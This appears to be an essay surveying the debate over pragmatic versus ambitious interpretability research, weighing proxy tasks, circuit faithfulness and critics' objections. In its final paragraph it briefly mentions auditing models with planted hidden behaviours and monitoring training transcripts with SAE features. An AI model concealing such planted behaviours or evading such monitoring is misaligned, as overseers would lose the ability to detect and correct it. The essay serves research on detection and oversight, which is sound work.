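By the end of 2025 the team had shifted its whole programme from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that matter directly for making advanced AI safe. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes this change and recommends that researchers measure their progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a safety goal. It also recommends that they start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only when those fail. Exploratory research is still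 welcome, but with a time limit and a proxy task to check the result. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, summarises him as thinking that the most ambitious form of the field is "probably dead".

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which comes from the research on weight-sparse models, replies that full understanding is still a reasonable goal, because knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on in a model. As evidence of progress, it cites circuits that are becoming simpler and more rigorously faithful. The claim about faithfulness is less secure because many small circuits failed on same-gender prompts in the replication on short stories.

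Other critics object to how pragmatists measure success. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if every project has to beat methods that ignore the network's internals, the projects that survive will be those that improve a metric, whether or not they improve anyone's understanding. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted what their theories would be good for. But it was just as hard to predict the value of research that led nowhere, so this argument doesn't help anyone decide what to fund.

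In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts describes how an attribution method from 2013 helped its inventors build the best image classifier of the time, and how the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state-space models, an alternative to transformers. In both cases, studying one network's internals improved later networks without requiring a complete account of any model. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* and Cammarata's essay on neurons express confidence that people can build understandable frontier systems.

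The pragmatists have the better case when researchers know what they are looking for. In audits of models with planted behaviours, tools that need only a model's outputs helped most. The pragmatists' approach is less suited to dangers nobody has thought of, because a proxy task has to start from a known problem. Anthropic's monitoring of training transcripts falls somewhere between the two programmes. It uses SAE features, which DeepMind had put aside, but only to find passages worth reading, so nobody has to understand the whole model first.
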